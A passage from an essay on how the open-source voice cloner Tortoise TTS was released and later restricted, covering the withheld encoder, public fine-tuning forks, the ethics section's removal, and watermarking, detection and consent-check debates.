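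But a watermark works only if the person generating the audio leaves it switched on. A company can easily enforce this on its own servers, but it is much harder to enforce when people run open code on their home computers. The watermark also has to survive compression and noise, as do the traces that detectors use. A missing watermark proves very little, because the clip could be genuine or come from a program that never adds one.

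Tortoise returns the vocoder's waveform unchanged, with no watermark, and Betker did not explain in the README why he chose a classifier instead. Many of the people who might misuse a free voice cloner are not skilled, and most users run a program without modifying it. A watermark would have identified their clips more reliably than a classifier with an unknown error rate. A skilled user could remove the watermark, which is the reason the deepfake developers gave for not adding one, and Betker might have given the same reason.

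He could also have used both a classifier and a watermark. mrfakename warns people not to use the StyleTTS 2 detector as a replacement for watermarking. A classifier can still examine clips from users who have removed the watermark, and it can be improved after the model is public. The developer cannot add a watermark to clips that people have already made, or make people who have their own copies of the program install a version that includes one.

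## Late 2022 to 2026: how the limits held and how the choices were received

### The missing encoder

The speech-token encoder was probably the most effective thing Betker held back, though he did not mention it in the ethics section. He explained the decision later in a GitHub reply, which the pseudonymous developer 152334H quoted in early 2023 in *Why can't TorToiSe be fine-tuned?* Betker wrote that Tortoise was "extremely potent when fine-tuned" and that people could easily use it to make deepfake voiceovers. He called withholding the encoder his "way of de-weaponizing it, to an extent".

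In the README, Betker worried about a larger model trained on more data, which few people could afford. Fine-tuning the finished model on one person's voice is much cheaper, but it works best with many hours of recordings, and the people with that much clean speech online are mostly public figures. So the missing encoder mainly protected the people whose voices, according to the README, Tortoise could not imitate convincingly anyway. Everyone else's voice could still be cloned from three short clips without the encoder.

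Users could not solve the problem by training an encoder of their own. Each of the 8,192 entries in its codebook, c₁ to c₈₁₉₂, is a list of numbers. The encoder converts a piece of a spectrogram, x, into a list of the same length, f(x), and outputs the position of the closest entry:

token = the k for which ‖f(x) − c_k‖ is smallest

The entries start out random, and training adjusts them only so that a decoder can rebuild the sound. The number assigned to each sound is therefore arbitrary. In 152334H's example, the original encoder turns a short clip into the tokens 39, 3258, 1892 and 8101, while an equally good new encoder might produce 2814, 3250, 982 and 5832. Tortoise's GPT-style model learned the original numbering, so it couldn't use the new tokens correctly. Anyone with a new encoder would have to retrain all of Tortoise except the vocoder.

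Betker knew he could explain the method and still prevent fine-tuning by withholding one file, his own trained encoder. He offered to tell people how to train an encoder but warned them that the result would not work with Tortoise's tokens "unless you are really lucky".

### The Rogan and Jobs podcast

In the same reply, Betker gave an example of what he feared: "the Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs podcast - that was Tortoise." Play.ht, a Dubai company that sells synthetic speech, had published an imaginary interview between Rogan, the podcaster, and Jobs, the late founder of Apple, in October 2022. *All Synthetic, All the Time*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the interview ran 19 minutes and that Play.ht had fine-tuned a language model on Jobs's biography to write the script.

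The producer's account of the voices differs from Betker's. According to *Synthetic Steve Jobs Interviewed by Deepfake Joe Rogan for AI-Powered Podcast* (2022), an article on the news site Voicebot, Play.ht made the voices with Peregrine, its own speech generator. In its introduction to the series, the company credits "Play.ht's ultra-realistic voices" and does not mention Tortoise.

Both accounts could be true, since Tortoise's licence allows companies to build products on it and sell them under other names. Play.ht also said it had used all the recordings of Jobs it could find online, which would fit a fine-tuned Tortoise and many other systems equally well. In the passage that 152334H quoted, Betker offered no evidence, not even a score from Tortoise-detect, which he had built to answer this kind of question. His claim remains unconfirmed, but if he was right, a company had used Tortoise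 to imitate two very famous people within six months of the README's assurance that such imitations would not fool most listeners. The Voicebot article gives that assurance some support, since it describes Jobs's voice as stilted.

### The Lexman project

There is much better evidence for another synthetic podcast. Johan Nordberg, who also contributed code to Tortoise, made an automated show in which an AI host called Lexman interviews imitations of real people, such as Elon Musk. He generated the scripts with GPT-3 and the speech with Tortoise. Nordberg explained in *Lexman Artificial Podcast* that the released version of Tortoise tended to switch voices mid-sentence, so Lexman's voice might suddenly become Joe Rogan's. He trained a classifier to reject these clips, but it missed those where both voices had the same intonation.

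Nordberg then fine-tuned Tortoise on several hundred hours of the Lex Fridman podcast. He called this "a huge improvement", and the program no longer produced anything totally unusable. But it often repeated the last word of a sentence, and its output occasionally sounded like someone with a speech impediment. It also did very badly with anyone who had not been on Fridman's show, which left Nordberg with about 200 possible guests. This supports Betker's view that fine-tuning makes Tortoise more powerful, at least for the voices in the new data. Nordberg did not test whether listeners could tell the generated voices from the real ones.

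Nordberg kept his method private because he was concerned about malicious use. He told readers that a critical component had "since been removed from the public release", so they would have to retrain some of the models from scratch. Betker had apparently published the encoder and later withdrawn it, and for a while the limit depended partly on the discretion of people like Nordberg. Nordberg did not resent the restriction, and he thanked Betker for releasing Tortoise for free and for answering so many questions on GitHub.

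### Fine-tuning becomes available

The encoder became public in early 2023, and 152334H then released fine-tuning code. Five days earlier, 152334H had praised Betker's decision to withhold the encoder as "a surprisingly cunning move" and congratulated him on his ingenuity if fine-tuning really proved impossible. In *Why can TorToiSe be fine-tuned?*, 152334H called Betker's handling of the file "a colossal mistake". 152334H was criticizing his execution, and did not discuss whether the restriction had been a good idea or what people might do with the new code.

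152334H guessed that Betker had expected that anyone able to write fine-tuning code would not release it. If so, he was right about Nordberg but wrong about 152334H. A restriction like this fails once one capable person disagrees with it, no matter how many others respect it.

By late March, fine-tuning no longer took much skill. *AI Voice Cloning* (mrq, 2023) described a fork of Tortoise (a copy modified by another developer) with installation scripts, a web interface and a simple tool for setting up training. The guide states that the project "is not endorsed by neonbjb" (Betker's GitHub username) and that mrq expected no ethical issues because people mostly wanted to make video-game characters say funny lines.

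That may have described most users accurately. But real actors usually voice video-game characters, and the same software works on a recording of anybody. The guide describes the tools as for "legitimate, local use", but mrq had no way to enforce this. In terms of the earlier argument, mrq had reduced d for fine-tuning to little more than the effort of following instructions.

### The training details

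Betker had withheld the training details "pending community feedback", but by early 2023 he had disclosed most of them. Ecosyste.ms has a copy of an older front page on which he linked to "a (very) rough draft of the Tortoise paper" and asked for comments. 152334H cited this draft before the encoder was public and considered the training process well documented.

The finished paper followed in May 2023. Betker gave the size, learning rate, batch size and total number of training examples for each of the main networks. He trained the GPT-style model, for instance, on 119 million samples in batches of 1,024. He used only clips shorter than six seconds for the first half of the training, then clips of up to 27 seconds, and finally fine-tuned the model on the clean recordings in LibriTTS and HiFiTTS. He described the encoder in similar detail.

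He also listed seven improvements for anyone building on Tortoise, including training "on more data for longer". In the README, he had given the likely effects of a larger model and dataset as his reason for keeping quiet, but he was now publishing the recipe with advice on how to scale it up. A developer still needed the audio, which Betker did not release, and far more computing power than he had, but well-funded companies could pay for both.

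The paper has no ethics section, and Betker did not explain in it why he had changed his mind. The release of the encoder cannot have prompted the disclosure, since the draft came first. Joining OpenAI may have influenced him. In the blog post about his new job, he wrote that Tortoise would have been a "non-starter" if OpenAI had not published its training settings, because he could not afford to find them by experiment. He praised the company for publishing them, which he noted was not the industry norm. It would have been natural for him to do the same for others, but he did not give this as his reason.

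In a copy of *TorToiSe* from May 2023 or later, the project's front page links to the paper at the top but further down still has Betker's outdated statement that he has no plans to release "the training configurations or methodology".

### Where the ethics section went

That copy has the complete ethics section, with all five reasons unchanged, but Betker had removed his invitation to any "ethical organization" with spare computing power and the passage in which he asked readers to imagine a speech model on the scale of GPT-3. He replaced them with a request for someone to maintain the project, describing himself as a "curmudgeony middle-aged AI 'guy' with more work than time". By then he was working at OpenAI and had access to a couple of hundred GPUs, so he had little need for the collaboration he had sought in 2022.

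The ethics section disappeared from the GitHub front page after that. A copy of *Tortoise-TTS* stored in July 2026 has no section on ethics, diversity, training or detection. It has instructions for installing Tortoise and making it run faster, but no mention of misuse or the classifier.

The change probably took place between May 2023 and about April 2024. The May date comes from the link to the paper. The shorter front page appears in a *TorToiSe* fork by a contributor who proposed changes to the main project around April 2024. That copy is undated and could be later. The page links to an online demonstration that dates from 21 September 2023, according to the *Tortoise-TTS* file history, so this version must be more recent.

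The ethics section survives word for word in a third-party copy of the project, in a separate file called *Advanced Usage*. The file also contains the instructions for Tortoise-detect and the notes on training and diversity, all after advice on generation settings and mixing voices. The move looks like housekeeping rather than just an effort to remove the warnings, because the instructions for collecting clips from YouTube also left the front page. Someone other than Betker may have shortened the page, since the closing notice now refers to him in the third person.

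However, a person who downloads a voice cloner is much more likely to read the front page than a file of advanced settings, and after the move, a person checking a suspicious recording might never find out that a classifier exists. The Hugging Face copy of *TorToiSe*, where people can download the weights, still had the full ethics section in June 2026. That copy uses the version 2.1 text from May 2022, so readers also see the old promise to withhold training details that have been public for years.

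### The classifier in later software

When Coqui adapted Tortoise for its own toolkit, it kept the classifier as a separate function, as in Betker's code. The function that produces speech returns the audio, the text and the voice data, but no classifier score. Including a score would be of little use, because the people who need to know whether a clip came from Tortoise are those who receive it.

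Coqui's *ⓍTTS*, a later model usually written XTTS, is "Built on Tortoise" and can clone a voice into other languages from a six-second clip, whereas Betker had recommended about thirty seconds of reference audio. It is not clear whether Coqui supplied a classifier with XTTS. Because the model changed, Betker's original classifier would need new testing before anyone relied on it to detect XTTS audio.

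In a short ethical notice included with its toolkit, Coqui asks users to "be mindful of any adversarial use cases" and to get in touch with any concerns. Betker's section was far more informative because he told readers what he thought the model could not do and why he was releasing it, which gave them claims to check.

### The feedback Betker received

Betker never reported what the community feedback was or how it affected his decisions. The GitHub issues give some idea of what users wanted. In Ecosyste.ms' *neonbjb/tortoise-tts issues and pull requests*, a partial list up to September 2024, most of the titles are about failed installations, slow generation and other languages. Several users asked for help with training. Two issues, "Add finetuning to repo" and "Reconsider release training script", were still open more than a year after the paper came out, so the published settings had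 not satisfied everyone.

None of the listed titles mentions misuse. This is weak evidence about what users thought, because the list is incomplete and a discussion can cover much more than its title suggests. People also use issue trackers to get software working, so anyone with ethical objections to Tortoise would probably raise them elsewhere.

A user also asked on Betker's Hugging Face account whether there were instructions for fine-tuning the model. The user raised the question in *unable to load the fine-tuned model*, after failing to load a fine-tuned, single-voice version that Betker had posted there. Betker was evidently willing to share a model fine-tuned on one voice, but not the means of fine-tuning it on others.

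### Misuse of Tortoise and of other voice cloners

Lexman and the celebrity clones in the Paperspace tutorial are documented uses of Tortoise to imitate famous people. Nordberg did not mention getting permission from the guests, and some of them might well have objected. But he presented the show as artificial, and neither case involved an attempt to deceive. The Rogan and Jobs interview was also openly synthetic, and the only evidence connecting it with Tortoise is Betker's statement.

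Some well-known cases of deception with cloned voices have no established link to Tortoise. Hugging Face, for example, cites the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice as a case of harmful voice cloning in general. Such cases are evidence that Betker was right to worry about the technology, but they can't be counted against his decision to release Tortoise.

The harm done with Tortoise itself would be hard to measure. Fraudsters seldom reveal which program they used, and Tortoise's audio has no watermark. An investigator could run Tortoise-detect, but its error rate is unknown and it may fail on a fine-tuned version. If only a few cases were confirmed, misuse could therefore still be either rare or common.

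### Betker's later views and other developers' choices

By October 2022, Betker was defending OpenAI, which many open-source developers criticised for being closed. In his post about joining the company, he wrote that AI systems were "dangerous and becoming more dangerous" and that safety concerns were behind many of OpenAI's decisions not to release its work. He admitted that he probably sounded like a "corporate shill". Another reason he gave for not releasing models was that preparing them for the public is tedious and many researchers would rather do something else.

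Betker still argued for openness. Secrecy alarmed him most: "Imagine a world where Cellebrite developed Tortoise but didn't tell anyone about it." Cellebrite sells police forces and governments tools for extracting data from phones. The example repeats the last of the README's five reasons, but names a company where the README had "any motivated corporation or state". Both support telling the public about a system more than they support releasing its weights. Betker also criticised laboratories that publish papers but never code, because outsiders then can't properly question the ethics of their systems. This is a better argument for releasing a model, but the README did not include it.

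In the same post he wrote that "we can all have a good laugh" about the safety concerns over GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had held back for months in 2019. Yet he wrote his reply about de-weaponizing Tortoise after the Rogan and Jobs podcast, which came out that same month. The two views are consistent, since a model that imitates a particular person's voice poses a more specific danger than one that writes text, though he did not explain this difference.

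OpenAI was much more restrictive with its own voice cloner, Voice Engine. GZERO Media's *that robot sounds just like you* reported in 2024 that a group of clients was testing the model, which could mimic a person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI required them to get the speaker's consent and to disclose that the voices were AI-generated, and it watermarked the audio. Because the model ran on its own computers, OpenAI could cut off a client who broke the rules. Betker lost that option when he let people download Tortoise's weights. But OpenAI's arrangement also kept outsiders from examining Voice Engine as they could Tortoise.

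In October 2025, Hugging Face proposed a consent gate to try to build permission into voice-cloning software that anyone can copy. A language model writes a new sentence of about 20 words in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model, for example Chatterbox. The speaker reads it into a microphone, and a speech-recognition program checks the words. If they match, the cloner uses the same recording as its reference clip. Because the sentence is new each time, a recording of an old interview won't pass the check. One reader reported building a version with XTTS, a descendant of Tortoise, although Betker never added such a check to Tortoise itself.

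Hugging Face acknowledged that a person could use another speech program to fake the consent sentence. Tortoise, which has no consent check, could in principle produce the recording needed to pass the check on a better voice cloner. There are also newer cloners without Tortoise's limitations, such as Qwen3-TTS, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that people could run on their own computers by 2026. By then, someone planning a fraud needed Tortoise much less than in April 2022, so restricting it further would have prevented little fraud.
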